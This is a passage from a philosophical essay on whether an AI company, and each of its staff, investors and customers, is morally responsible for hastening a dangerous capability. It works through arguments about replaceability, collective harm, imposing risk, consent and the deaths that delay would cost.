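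A substitute can also strengthen the case for acting, most obviously when the substitute would behave worse. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will go on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

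A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams didn't dispute those results. He objected that utilitarianism weighs George's convictions against everyone else's wishes as if they were just one more preference, when he has built his life on them. He also thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do if we don't.

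George would slow the work down compared with his replacement, whereas a racing company speeds it up. But unlike the April rain, he would help to cause what he delays if the laboratory finishes a weapon he helped to design. He is closer to the massage that puts off one death and brings about another. An AI researcher who joins a company to slow it down can likewise be one of the makers of the technology he delays, so he can't assume that the delay clears him of responsibility for it.

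The philosopher William MacAskill used replaceability to defend some careers that people often think immoral. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he argued that someone can often do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away much of the pay than by working for a charity. Whoever would otherwise have taken the job would probably have given away much less, while the charity could probably have found someone else nearly as good. The argument depends on comparing a person with her actual replacement rather than assuming the job would go unfilled. It works best where the job would do about the same harm whoever held it, and less well for someone with a rare talent for making dangerous systems more capable, because her replacement will be slower.

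### Three ways to say that someone else would do it

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover examined the excuses that somebody else will do the thing anyway and that one person's part is too small to matter. He contrasted them with what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who follows this principle refuses to take part whatever others will do. Most people seem to be less strict, and think it makes at least some difference if someone else would do the same thing. Developers who say that others would build the technology anyway may mean any of three things, and Delta's case is different for each.

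#### The harm is no greater

In the example as first described, Delta leaves some people worse off. Its rivals would have built the same capability, but they would have needed two more months, and that delay would still have had some value. Delta could truthfully say that nobody is worse off because of it if a rival had been ready to release an equally dangerous system on the same day. Delta would then be like Sassan with his timing matched. It would still have done harm if its own system killed people, but its counterfactual difference would be zero.

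In practice Delta can't know its rivals' plans as well as Sassan knows Baxter's. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would have matched its date, and a 10 percent chance that the nearest rival was two months behind. On those estimates, Delta brings the capability forward by an average of about six days instead of two months, and the added chance of catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.02 percentage points. That reduction is real, but a company can wrongly convince itself of one by exaggerating how close its rivals are, and it has a commercial motive to do so. Only measurement can establish how far ahead a real company is.

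Doing harm may be wrong even when the harm is no greater than what would have happened otherwise. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from Kamm in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where there are also five people. Kamm thinks he clearly must not turn it, though either choice would be acceptable if doing harm were no worse than allowing it. Her case is relevant to Delta if its system would endanger different people than a rival's would have. The comparison is weaker if both systems threaten everybody equally, because then nobody is endangered to spare somebody else.

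#### I do it more safely

Delta might instead say that the world is better off with it in the lead because its rivals are more careless. This reverses George's situation, since the more scrupulous party does the work, though Delta speeds the work up instead of slowing it down. If so, Delta lowers each person's chance of dying, which is a much better reason than Franz or Sassan could offer. It resembles a surgeon's reason for performing a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

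But the comparison with George assumes that Delta's release would replace a rival's. George would fill the laboratory's only vacancy and so keep out the keener chemist, and Sassan's victim can die only once, but Delta's rivals can still release their systems after Delta releases its own. Suppose a rival's system carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and Delta's carries 0.2%, and that Delta's haste adds another 0.2 percentage points by leaving less time to prepare. If Delta's system completely replaces the rival's, the total risk is 0.4%, which is better than 0.5%. If the rival still goes ahead two months later as planned, the total is 0.9%. On these figures, Delta makes the world safer only if it removes more than four-fifths of the danger from its rival, for instance by driving it out of the market or getting it to copy Delta's precautions. A company that makes this excuse therefore has to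 explain how its own work prevents other people's.

The same is partly true of George, since the keener chemist may find work at another weapons laboratory. If he does, George has added a chemist to the field instead of replacing one.

Consent is another difficulty. A surgeon who operated without asking a patient who was able to decide couldn't justify it by saying that the patient would probably have died anyway. Delta hasn't asked the 8 billion people whom its system might kill. It may reply that objecting would be irrational if their risk goes down, but many of them would dispute its figures, and it is not obvious why Delta's own estimate should decide the matter. On the other hand, Delta doesn't intend anyone's death, so it isn't like someone who discovers a plot to murder Bob and tries to murder him first by a method slightly less likely to work.

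If five rival AI companies each sincerely believe they are the most careful of the five, at least four of them are mistaken. Each company that joins the race because of this belief gives the others another reason to hurry.

#### Refusing changes nothing

Delta might admit that the system is dangerous and that it has no special talent for making it safe, but say that refusing to build it would achieve nothing. That can be false even if a rival is ready to build an identical system. If a leading company shut down its most profitable work because it thought the work might kill everyone, legislators and employees at other companies would notice. This might change nothing, but the effect would depend partly on whether the company stopped quietly or explained its reasons to a parliament. George has less chance of influencing others by refusing, since few people would hear about a chemist who turned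 down a job.

Bennett identified a confusion that makes this excuse seem better than it is. People sometimes reason that if something bad would have happened without them, they can't be responsible for it even if they were there and could have prevented it. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Bennett thought only "a muddle" could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". If Delta really can't prevent the harm, even by speaking out, it has one less reason to refuse, but it would still be building the system that does the harm.

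The excuse has an odd result when every company uses it. Suppose Delta and two rivals will all be ready on 1 January, and nobody else can be ready before 1 March. Each of the three can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the capability would still arrive on 1 January. If all three stopped, it would not arrive before 1 March. So if the excuse cleared one of them, it would clear them all, and nobody would be to blame for the loss of two months that the three could have prevented together. The eight people who voted to have a rival's legs broken were in the same position. Only six of the ten votes were needed, so each of them could say that the motion would have passed without him, but that hardly clears them.

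The facts may still give each company a reason to prefer a joint halt to stopping alone. If Delta's only reason for continuing is that the others will continue, it should be willing to stop when they do, provided that each can check on the others. Refusing such an agreement would show that it had other reasons, such as profit. Sassan had a similar option. He could have saved Victor by turning his gun on Baxter, though not by merely holding his fire. Delta can't lawfully force its rivals to stop, but it can ask a government to do so. If it instead lobbies against a rule that would bind all three companies, it is helping its rivals to continue while using their work as an excuse for its own.

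## Very small shares in a very large harm

Delta's staff can make the same excuse that Delta makes about its rivals. If one engineer resigns, the other 3,999 employees carry on, and the dangerous capability may arrive on the same day as if she had stayed. An investor can say much the same about his money, and a customer about her subscription. But if all of them withdrew, Delta could not build anything. Philosophers speak of collective harm when many people together cause a serious harm although no single act seems to affect it.

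### Beans and electric shocks

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a story of Glover's about bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's plate of beans. A week later they return with moral qualms, which they lose when they notice that each plate holds 100 beans and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, although no bandit has taken more than one bean from anybody.

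The bandits mistakenly count a loss that is too small to notice as no loss. If each of the 100 bandits had caused no loss, the 100 villagers would have lost nothing, but they are missing 10,000 beans. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains it, each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. Each took 100 beans, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

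A harder case comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky describes a version in which a thousand torturers each turn up the dial of an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between any setting and the next, but he is in agony by the last. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him. Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, the torturers are mistaken to judge each act only by the difference it makes alone.

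A bandit who takes a bean leaves his victim with one bean fewer. It is less clear that a torturer who turns the dial one notch adds any pain, since pain that nobody feels hardly seems to be pain. The philosopher Julia Nefsky also asks why a torturer whose notch changed nothing should count as part of the group that together does the harm. Parfit proposed further principles to settle who belongs to that group, but she reports that he later admitted they left out the acts he wanted to include.

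### A one in a thousand chance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that the harm in such cases comes in steps, even if nobody can see where the steps are. His example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. A butcher doesn't order another chicken every time he sells one, so most purchases seem to change nothing.

Suppose a supplier orders 1,000 more chickens each time it sells 1,000. A buyer who doesn't know how many it has sold since the last order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a new one. If she does, 1,000 more chickens suffer. Her expected effect, the size of the effect multiplied by its probability, is therefore one chicken. This equals the average effect of all the purchases, and it stays the same if the supplier orders 25 at a time or 10,000, because she is proportionally less likely to trigger a larger order.

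Kagan then corrected a detail. If the day's sales come to exactly 3,000, all 3,000 buyers made a difference to the third order, not just the last. If any one of them had stayed at home, sales would have stopped at 2,999 and the supplier would have ordered 1,000 fewer chickens. At a total such as 3,417, no buyer made a difference. A buyer therefore makes a difference only if the total is an exact multiple of 1,000, and the chance of that is still 1 in 1,000.

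The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a more general version of this reasoning. The total effect of many acts is the sum of what each act adds to the effect of those before it. If the total is bad, at least one addition must be bad, and the average addition is the total divided by the number of acts. But this is an average over every possible position in the series, and a real buyer occupies only one. Her expected effect equals the average only if she is roughly as likely to be near a step as anywhere else.

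Kagan accepted that this reasoning can fail. If reliable informants told him that 66 other people would buy chickens that day, and that the butcher ordered more whenever sales reached a multiple of 25, he would know that his purchase made no difference. He thought people rarely have such knowledge.

### Slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that we often know enough to put the chance far below Kagan's figure. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase to have an expected effect of one shirt. But sales have never come close to 18,000, so the chance is almost zero.

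Real supply chains contain slack of this kind. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, whatever the price of beef. Budolfson argued that these buffers don't have to be large if they are reliable. Similarly, if we know that a candidate has a solid lead in an election, even a modest one, we know that a single vote is very unlikely to decide it.

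Alastair Norcross, who had defended the same reasoning as Kagan, thinks the objections do not undermine the original calculations, and that quite different figures would still justify giving up meat. How much the second point helps depends on the size of the harm. Even if a hundredth of a chicken's suffering does not outweigh the pleasure of a dinner, a hundredth of a very large harm can outweigh much greater benefits.

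### Harm without steps

Kagan's reasoning requires a step that someone's act can trigger. The torturers' case doesn't seem to contain one, but Kagan argued that it must. Suppose the victim is asked at every setting whether he is in pain. He answers no when the current is off and yes at the thousandth notch, so his answer must change at some notch. Kagan concluded that the victim could feel the difference that notch made.

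Nefsky rejects Kagan's argument. One problem is that someone unsure whether a tingle counts as pain may give different answers at two settings that feel exactly alike. Similarly, someone watching sand pile up grain by grain must start calling it a heap at some point, but we don't infer that a single grain made it one. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but defends Kagan's conclusion, arguing that the leading theories of vagueness imply that every case of collective harm has a threshold. By contrast, *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* holds that there may be no fact about whether one contribution made a difference, but that people still have some reason not to make a harm more secure.

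In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky said that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to it, so her own solution does not depend on finding a step. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which 10,000 men are dying of thirst in the desert and 10,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for them. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he won't notice. But while it is uncertain how much water the men will get, adding a pint makes progress towards relieving them. If a machine were certain to fill the cart anyway, adding a pint would be useless.

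Nefsky also thinks that some contributions are useless even when the outcome is open. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together. The quarter would add to the money in the machine but couldn't help buy any food, so its owner has no reason to put it in.

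Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, objects to Nefsky's account. The question in his title is hard to answer if the men will be exactly as thirsty without your pint, because it is then unclear what they would lose if you drank it yourself.

### Four thousand deaths each

By taking away two months, Delta adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which amounts to 16 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. An equal share for each of the 4,000 staff is 4,000 expected deaths and about 22 minutes of the two months.

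These figures are averages and don't measure any particular person's counterfactual difference. Suppose Delta would lose its whole two-month lead if it lost any one member of staff. Then each person makes a difference of 16 million expected deaths, and the total for all 4,000 staff is 64 billion, eight times the number of people alive. If Delta could instead replace anyone overnight with somebody just as good, each person would make no difference, and the total would be zero. Delta has done the same thing in both cases, and an equal share is still 4,000 expected deaths per person.

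Kagan objected to equal shares for a similar reason. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, an equal share credits each of them with five lives. One of the five might then think it better to stay than to leave and save a stranger whom nobody else can reach, even though the other four would still save all 25. Gesang makes a related point in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*. A formula that assigns each person's emissions a proportional share of the harm from climate change does not measure expected effects, because it ignores how likely the emissions are to have any effect.

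It is also unclear who should share the harm. Delta might have 100 million customers as well as 4,000 staff, and it needs both. Dividing the 16 million expected deaths among the customers gives each of them 0.16 of an expected death. But the same deaths have already been divided among the staff, so this counts the whole harm twice, and dividing it among the investors too would count it a third time.

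Kagan's method does better because it is based on effects. Suppose Delta can release the capability only on the first of a month. An engineer whose work saves 22 minutes will usually change nothing, but she has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting the system finished in time for a release one month earlier, causing 8 million expected deaths. Her expected contribution is again 4,000 deaths. But if Delta always finishes a fortnight before the release date, her 22 minutes almost certainly make no difference.

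Spare applicants are another source of slack. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that Delta would immediately replace an engineer with somebody equally good, and a 5 percent chance that it would never replace her. If her work would otherwise have had the average effect, her expected effect falls from 4,000 deaths to 200. It may fall less if the new engineer comes from a team that was working on safeguards. To get the figure below one, the chance of replacement would have to exceed 99.97 percent. Norcross's point is therefore stronger here than for chickens, because slack can remove nearly all of an engineer's share and still leave more harm than most careers could justify. This assumes that nothing offsets the harm. It also assumes that an expected death counts morally about as much as an actual one, which is disputed.

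Investors often face more slack. If Delta has more offers of capital than it needs, another investor can replace one who stays away. Delta's progress may also be limited by the supply of advanced chips. When the manufacturers have sold everything they can make, additional money is like the quarter in Nefsky's vending machine, since it can't buy anything that would speed Delta up. The money might still matter if it lets Delta outbid a rival for the same chips, but then the rival slows down. A chip shortage also limits what an additional engineer can achieve, unless she is skilled at making a system learn as much with fewer chips, in which case the shortage makes her more important.

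Budolfson said that we should use whatever we know about the actual chances instead of assuming the average. His criticism can therefore raise someone's expected effect as well as lower it. A customer usually knows nothing about Delta's plans for expansion, and her subscription probably makes no difference to them. But an engineer may know that she is the only person who understands the training software, in which case it would be dishonest to count herself as just one of 4,000.

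The difficulty about steps in pain seems less serious for Delta than for the torturers. A probability can be higher without anybody feeling it, and researchers might finish a safeguard in any of the minutes that Delta takes away. Nefsky's idea of helping is more useful here for sorting contributions. An engineer who solves a problem holding up the project has helped to hasten the capability, even if a colleague would have solved it that afternoon, but someone who tidies the slides for a meeting about the problem probably hasn't.

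### Sunday drives

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that people have a duty to avoid very small contributions to climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he surveyed the moral principles that might establish such a duty and concluded that none could be defended. His best-known example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. In a later paper, quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018), he and Ewan Kingston called this "joyguzzling" and denied that morality requires us to refrain from it.

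College of Charleston's *It's Not My Fault*, a teaching outline of his argument, lists several concessions that narrow the denial. It may be morally better not to waste fuel, we may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and people who often drive this way should perhaps feel guilty. Applied to Delta, his view would be that an engineer who resigns deserves praise, but one who stays has broken no duty by adding her small part.

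The number of other drivers is a strong point in the driver's favour. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* reports Budolfson's argument that if one drive pushes emissions past a dangerous level, other people's drives would have done so a moment later anyway. John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a moment's difference can change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. She concludes that a drive has a real chance of doing harm only if global emissions happen to peak exactly at a dangerous level, which is possible but very unlikely.

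Yet Nefsky still thinks Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion can't be right. She imagines Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV to a shop down the street. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and drives only occasionally, to go hiking in the woods. If the expected harm of a drive is negligible, Ms. Lavish has done nothing wrong. If it is large enough to make her drives wrong, then Ms. Green's outings are wrong too, since they may produce as many emissions and give as much pleasure. Nefsky concludes that we need an "imperfect" view. People can meet an imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, in different ways and need not meet it on every occasion.

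*Don't Join the Joyride*, another reply to Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, argues that we may have obligations even when our contribution is a tiny part of the total, and that emissions are not a case of overkill.

For Delta's engineers, though, the best reply is that they are not much like Sunday drivers. A driver is one of billions, whereas an engineer is one of 4,000 and works on the same project every day for years. Delta hired her and pays her because it expects her work to make a difference. The harms also differ, because a dangerous level of emissions does about the same harm if the world reaches it a second later, whereas much or all of the harm from hastening a dangerous capability is the lost time. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is much stronger for Delta's customers, since there may be 100 million of them and losing one would hardly affect the company.

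### Why blame need not add up to 100 percent

The blame for a harm can total more or less than 100 percent, so dividing the deaths equally among the staff doesn't show that each member deserves one four-thousandth of the blame. If two heirs each put half of a fatal dose into their uncle's tea, knowing what the other has done, both are murderers and each is fully to blame, which makes a total of 200 percent. If a thousand people each contributed to a death through a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, all of them may have an excuse, and the total would then be zero.

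Blame depends on what each person knew, could control and had reason to do, and other people's involvement does not reduce any of these. A chief executive and a chairman can each be wholly to blame for the same decision. Compensation, however, has to be divided among those responsible because the victims' losses come to a fixed amount, and courts have sometimes divided it by market share.

People can also owe something without being to blame. Kutz, who bases complicity on taking part in a joint project, gives the example of two friends on a picnic. One fetches the drinks while the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend with the drinks did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the damage. After a disaster, a payroll clerk at Delta who had no idea of the danger might also owe some response.

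The size of a person's effect still matters to blame, because it affects what the person had reason to do. Katz argues that a customer's purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when the wrong would have happened without it, but acknowledges that because the contribution is so small, it is unclear why the customer should not make the purchase.

### Blaming the company

Another option is to blame Delta rather than its members. Walsh argues that the duty to reduce collective harm falls on the group, and that individuals don't acquire a duty merely because they can make a useful contribution. This is hard to apply to motorists, since they don't make decisions as a group, but Delta has a board, a budget and a policy on when to release its systems. If one engineer leaves, Delta can hire another, but if the company stops, the two months are saved, at least in the example as first described.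 So the company makes a large difference even if each of its members makes almost none.

Budolfson's example strengthens this case. Suppose factory farmers bred more animals than they needed so that no single purchase could affect how many they bred. Customers would then have less reason not to buy meat, although the farmers would be behaving even worse. Delta could do the same by keeping a reserve of engineers to replace anyone who resigned. That would reduce the difference each staff member made, but it would not make Delta's conduct any better, and anyone who considered only the staff would miss this.

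A company can also act against the judgment of most of its directors. Suppose Delta's policy is to release a system only if the safeguards work and a rival is about to release something similar. Of its three directors, Ann thinks both conditions hold, Bert accepts only the first and Carol only the second. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and Delta releases the system, even though Bert and Carol would have stopped it in a direct vote on the release. If the release turns out badly, it would be odd to blame Bert or Carol for wanting it, but Delta has still made a bad decision and can change how it makes decisions in future.

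Delta can't change anything unless people act. Bert and Carol could have seen what the two votes would lead to and asked for a third. The company has no conscience, and if a court fines it, the shareholders pay, including those who bought their shares the week before. So blaming the company is a poor substitute for blaming the people who could have made it act differently.

Kagan asked whether each member of a group inherits the group's duties, and thought the answer far from clear. In a company, much of the answer depends on people's jobs. If Delta ought to wait two months, the chief executive ought to postpone the release, and the directors ought to vote for the delay. An engineer ought at least not to hide a problem that would justify waiting. The payroll clerk can't postpone the release, and refusing to pay her colleagues would not be a reasonable way to try.

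## Imposing a risk, and the lives that delay would cost

Delta's haste will probably kill nobody, since it adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Philosophers usually test the constraint against doing harm on cases where the agent knows what will happen. The rescuers in the jeep, for example, know that they will kill the man on the road if they drive on. An AI developer knows only that it might kill people, and it isn't obvious how the constraint applies to imposing a risk of death.

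### How probable the harm has to be

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him. You may shoot if he means to kill them, but not if he is innocent because he has no idea of the danger, and you can't tell which is true. Someone who thinks that we must never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit, needs a rule for such cases, and Jackson and Smith argued that every candidate fails.

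Suppose the rule is that you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 percent. Two skiers on two slopes are each about to bury ten people, and each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rule permits you to shoot each of them. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is nearly 8 percent, so the rule forbids the two acts taken together. You could avoid this by forbidding every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person, but then you could not drive to work or serve peanuts to a guest.

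One might reply that each skier has his own claim, and that his chance of being innocent is 4 percent whatever happens on the other slope. That seems reasonable for skiers, but it doesn't help with AI, because the same people bear the risk each time. If a company were free to add up to 0.15 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying with each decision, Delta's directors could approve one month of haste in March and another in April, even though they could not have approved both at once.

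A fixed limit also ignores how many people might die. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, imagine a button that gives you some modest benefit and has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. You should obviously reconsider, but the limit gives you no reason to.

Most people who accept the constraint don't think it is absolute, and they can do without a limit. Suppose that a death you cause counts as much as ten deaths you fail to prevent, as in the made-up rule for the jeep. A 1 percent chance of killing someone then counts as much as a 10 percent chance of letting someone die. Risks count in proportion to their size, and two months of haste count exactly twice as much as one. MacAskill and Mogensen use a method of this kind, taken from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The agent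 ranks the possible outcomes by the strength of the moral reasons for and against bringing them about, then takes an average weighted by probability.

### The Paralysis Argument

If every small chance of doing harm counts, ordinary life begins to look wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen start with the example of a drive to the supermarket, which briefly delays some cars and lets others through. Some of the people in those cars will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different child who is born then affects the timing of other people's lives, which changes who else is born. After a few centuries, the trip may have caused a great many people to exist who would otherwise never have lived.

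Some of them will cause deaths. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. Because you went out for milk, some people will eventually die young who would otherwise have lived long lives.

The trip also saves lives, since it prevents the births of some motorists who would have killed somebody. MacAskill and Mogensen's next premise is that you have no reason to expect more harms than benefits, or the reverse. The harms and benefits cancel out for a utilitarian, but not for someone who accepts the constraint, because harming people then weighs more heavily than benefiting them to the same degree. Otherwise, it would be permissible for the rescuers to run over one man to save five.

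The remaining premise concerns what happens if you stay at home. People will still be born and still crash their cars, but you will only have allowed it. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that saving lives yourself has no matching advantage over letting them be saved. Suppose you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five whom you can't reach. You ought to hand it over, so it can't matter much that you do the saving yourself.

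It follows that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen mention that the ideal death in Jainism is to sit still until you starve, which ensures that you harm no living thing. They think the conclusion is absurd and counts against the constraint.

They compare daily life to rolling a pair of magic dice for a dollar. If the total is below average, the roll saves somebody's life. Otherwise, it kills somebody. Nearly everyone who accepts the constraint against doing harm would refuse to roll, yet a trip to the supermarket looks like much the same gamble, taken for groceries instead of a dollar.

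Several of the obvious replies would also excuse AI developers. One is that harm doesn't count as yours if it comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator. They think he should refuse even if a less scrupulous competitor will then make the sale, and that the natural explanation is that selling would actively involve him in the killing. On this view, Delta can't escape the constraint in the copy case merely because a rival built the system that killed people.

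Another reply, that the route from the supermarket to the crash is too tangled for the shopper to count as doing harm, fails because people can kill by means they don't understand. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box with millions of hidden mechanisms and a button on top. Nobody knows how it works, but if you press the button, a woman in the front row will die. You would plainly kill her by pressing it. Similarly, a company whose system kills people can't defend itself by saying that nobody understood how the system worked.

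*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a philosophy blog post, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the constraint might cover only harm that we intend or use as a means. Shoppers could then go out again, because they don't intend any crashes. But the merchants who sold poisonous oil for cooking didn't intend any deaths either, and neither does Delta. The post concedes that most people would want a stronger constraint that also forbids the rescuers from driving over the man on the road.

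MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to respect the constraint against doing harm without becoming inactive is to devote one's life to improving the distant future. Southan's *Summary* explains that large enough benefits can outweigh even heavily weighted harms, and that only tireless work for future people seems likely to produce benefits on that scale. This standard demands a lot of ordinary people. Some AI developers would readily accept it, since they believe their own work is of this kind, and many of the people trying to stop them believe the same about theirs.

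### Whose risk goes up

A less demanding solution is to look at each person's prospects in advance. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the conduct raises somebody's ex ante risk. As far as anyone can tell, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person in the distant future as to kill her. On this view, any remote harm the trip does is therefore no harder to justify than harm you allow, and you may make the trip.

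You do raise the risk to pedestrians along the way, and the constraint applies to that. But the risk is small, you have a licence and insurance, and the pedestrians benefit from a world with ambulances and delivery vans. So raising someone's risk makes an act harder to justify, but doesn't by itself make it wrong.

Unruh's view has an awkward implication. If the enchanted dice were exactly as likely to save a life as to end one, and nobody could tell who would be saved or killed, rolling them might raise nobody's ex ante risk, and the dollar would then seem to be reason enough to roll. Perhaps we should accept this, but it is hard to believe that rolling makes no difference.

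Hastening AI differs from a trip to the supermarket because developers can describe the danger. They have published accounts of how their systems might escape control or help someone make a weapon, and some have estimated the chance of disaster. They can't assume that their work is as likely to prevent such harm as to cause it. Nor can a company lower the risk it imposes by avoiding tests in order to stay ignorant. A driver who never checks his brakes endangers people just as much as one who knows that they are worn, so we should judge risk by the evidence that the company could reasonably have obtained.

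AI that arrives sooner may also cure people sooner, so what matters is whether haste raises a person's total risk of dying, which depends heavily on her age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying in any given year, or about 0.01 percent in two months. Even if AI abolished every other cause of death on the day it arrived, getting it two months sooner would lower her risk by only 0.01 percentage points, while Delta's haste would raise it by 0.2. On the same assumption, a 90-year-old with a one in five chance of dying within the year would see her risk fall by more than 3 percentage points, so Delta's haste would lower her total risk. The two effects balance for someone whose chance of dying within a year is 1.2 percent, a level most people in rich countries reach in their sixties.

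Delta's haste therefore raises the ex ante risk to most people alive, and on Unruh's view the constraint applies. It would not apply if Delta made everybody safer, as Amodei thinks a careful company at the front might do. This defence would be much better than replaceability, because Delta would then need no stronger justification for harm it did than for harm it allowed. But Delta would have to lower the risk to each person, not just the average risk.

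### Consent

People can make a risk acceptable by agreeing to it, as a stuntman does when he lets a colleague drive a car at him. Delta's staff have perhaps agreed to the danger they create for themselves, but almost nobody else they endanger has. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom insists that nobody should build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, without informed consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

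A majority can't consent for the people it outvotes. If six out of ten passengers want the pilot to try a loop, the other four still haven't agreed to it. Yet majorities can legitimately impose some risks, for example when a town council approves an airport. Haggstrom's proposal may therefore make more sense as a demand for a fair decision than for consent. It would rule out a choice made by a few executives and their investors, however good their reasons.

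Developers could point out that nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to wait. But the sick want help that they don't yet have, whereas the healthy want others not to endanger them. If, as Foot thought, claims to be left alone are generally stronger than claims to be helped, then lack of consent is a bigger problem for haste than for delay.

We might instead ask what sensible people would agree to. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss the idea that an act is justifiable if, judged in advance, it makes somebody's prospects better and nobody's worse, so that nobody has a selfish reason to object. They don't think this reply defeats their argument. It wouldn't help Delta in any case, because a 20-year-old has a strong selfish reason to object.

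### People who would not otherwise have been born

If a trip to the supermarket changes who is born, the early arrival of a powerful technology certainly does. People would change jobs, move house and meet different partners. Within a few years, hardly any of the children being born would have existed if AI had arrived two months later. This leads to the non-identity problem, which is mainly due to Parfit. Suppose that Delta's haste leads to a catastrophe in 30 years that kills a woman of 25. If Delta had waited, she would never have been born. If her short life was worth living, it is hard to say that Delta made her worse off.

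That would be a strange reason to excuse Delta. Suppose a landlord opens a block of flats two months early, without removing the asbestos. Two tenants meet during the first week and have a child, and the asbestos later makes the child ill. The couple would never have met if the landlord had waited, but few of us would tell the child that she has nothing to complain about. MacAskill and Mogensen likewise count the non-identity problem among the objections that fail to defend the constraint against their argument.

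The problem may limit Unruh's solution, though, because someone who will exist only if Delta hurries has no earlier level of risk for Delta to raise. To protect her, the constraint needs another account of harm, perhaps one on which Delta harms her by putting her in a bad condition, even if she would not otherwise have existed.

None of this justifies the risk Delta imposes on people already alive. A child who is ten today will exist whether AI arrives in March or in May, and Delta's haste makes her more likely to die. If we count only living people, the non-identity problem disappears. Counting this way also favors developers most, because it leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction.

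### The people who die waiting

The best argument for hastening AI development is that waiting is deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning that AI might exterminate us, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He considers only people who already exist, and assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure disease and ageing.

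In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it they would have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance *P* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *P* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

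Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long we should wait. In this version the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at a constant rate. If *p* is the initial chance of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the wait that gives people the most years is

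*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

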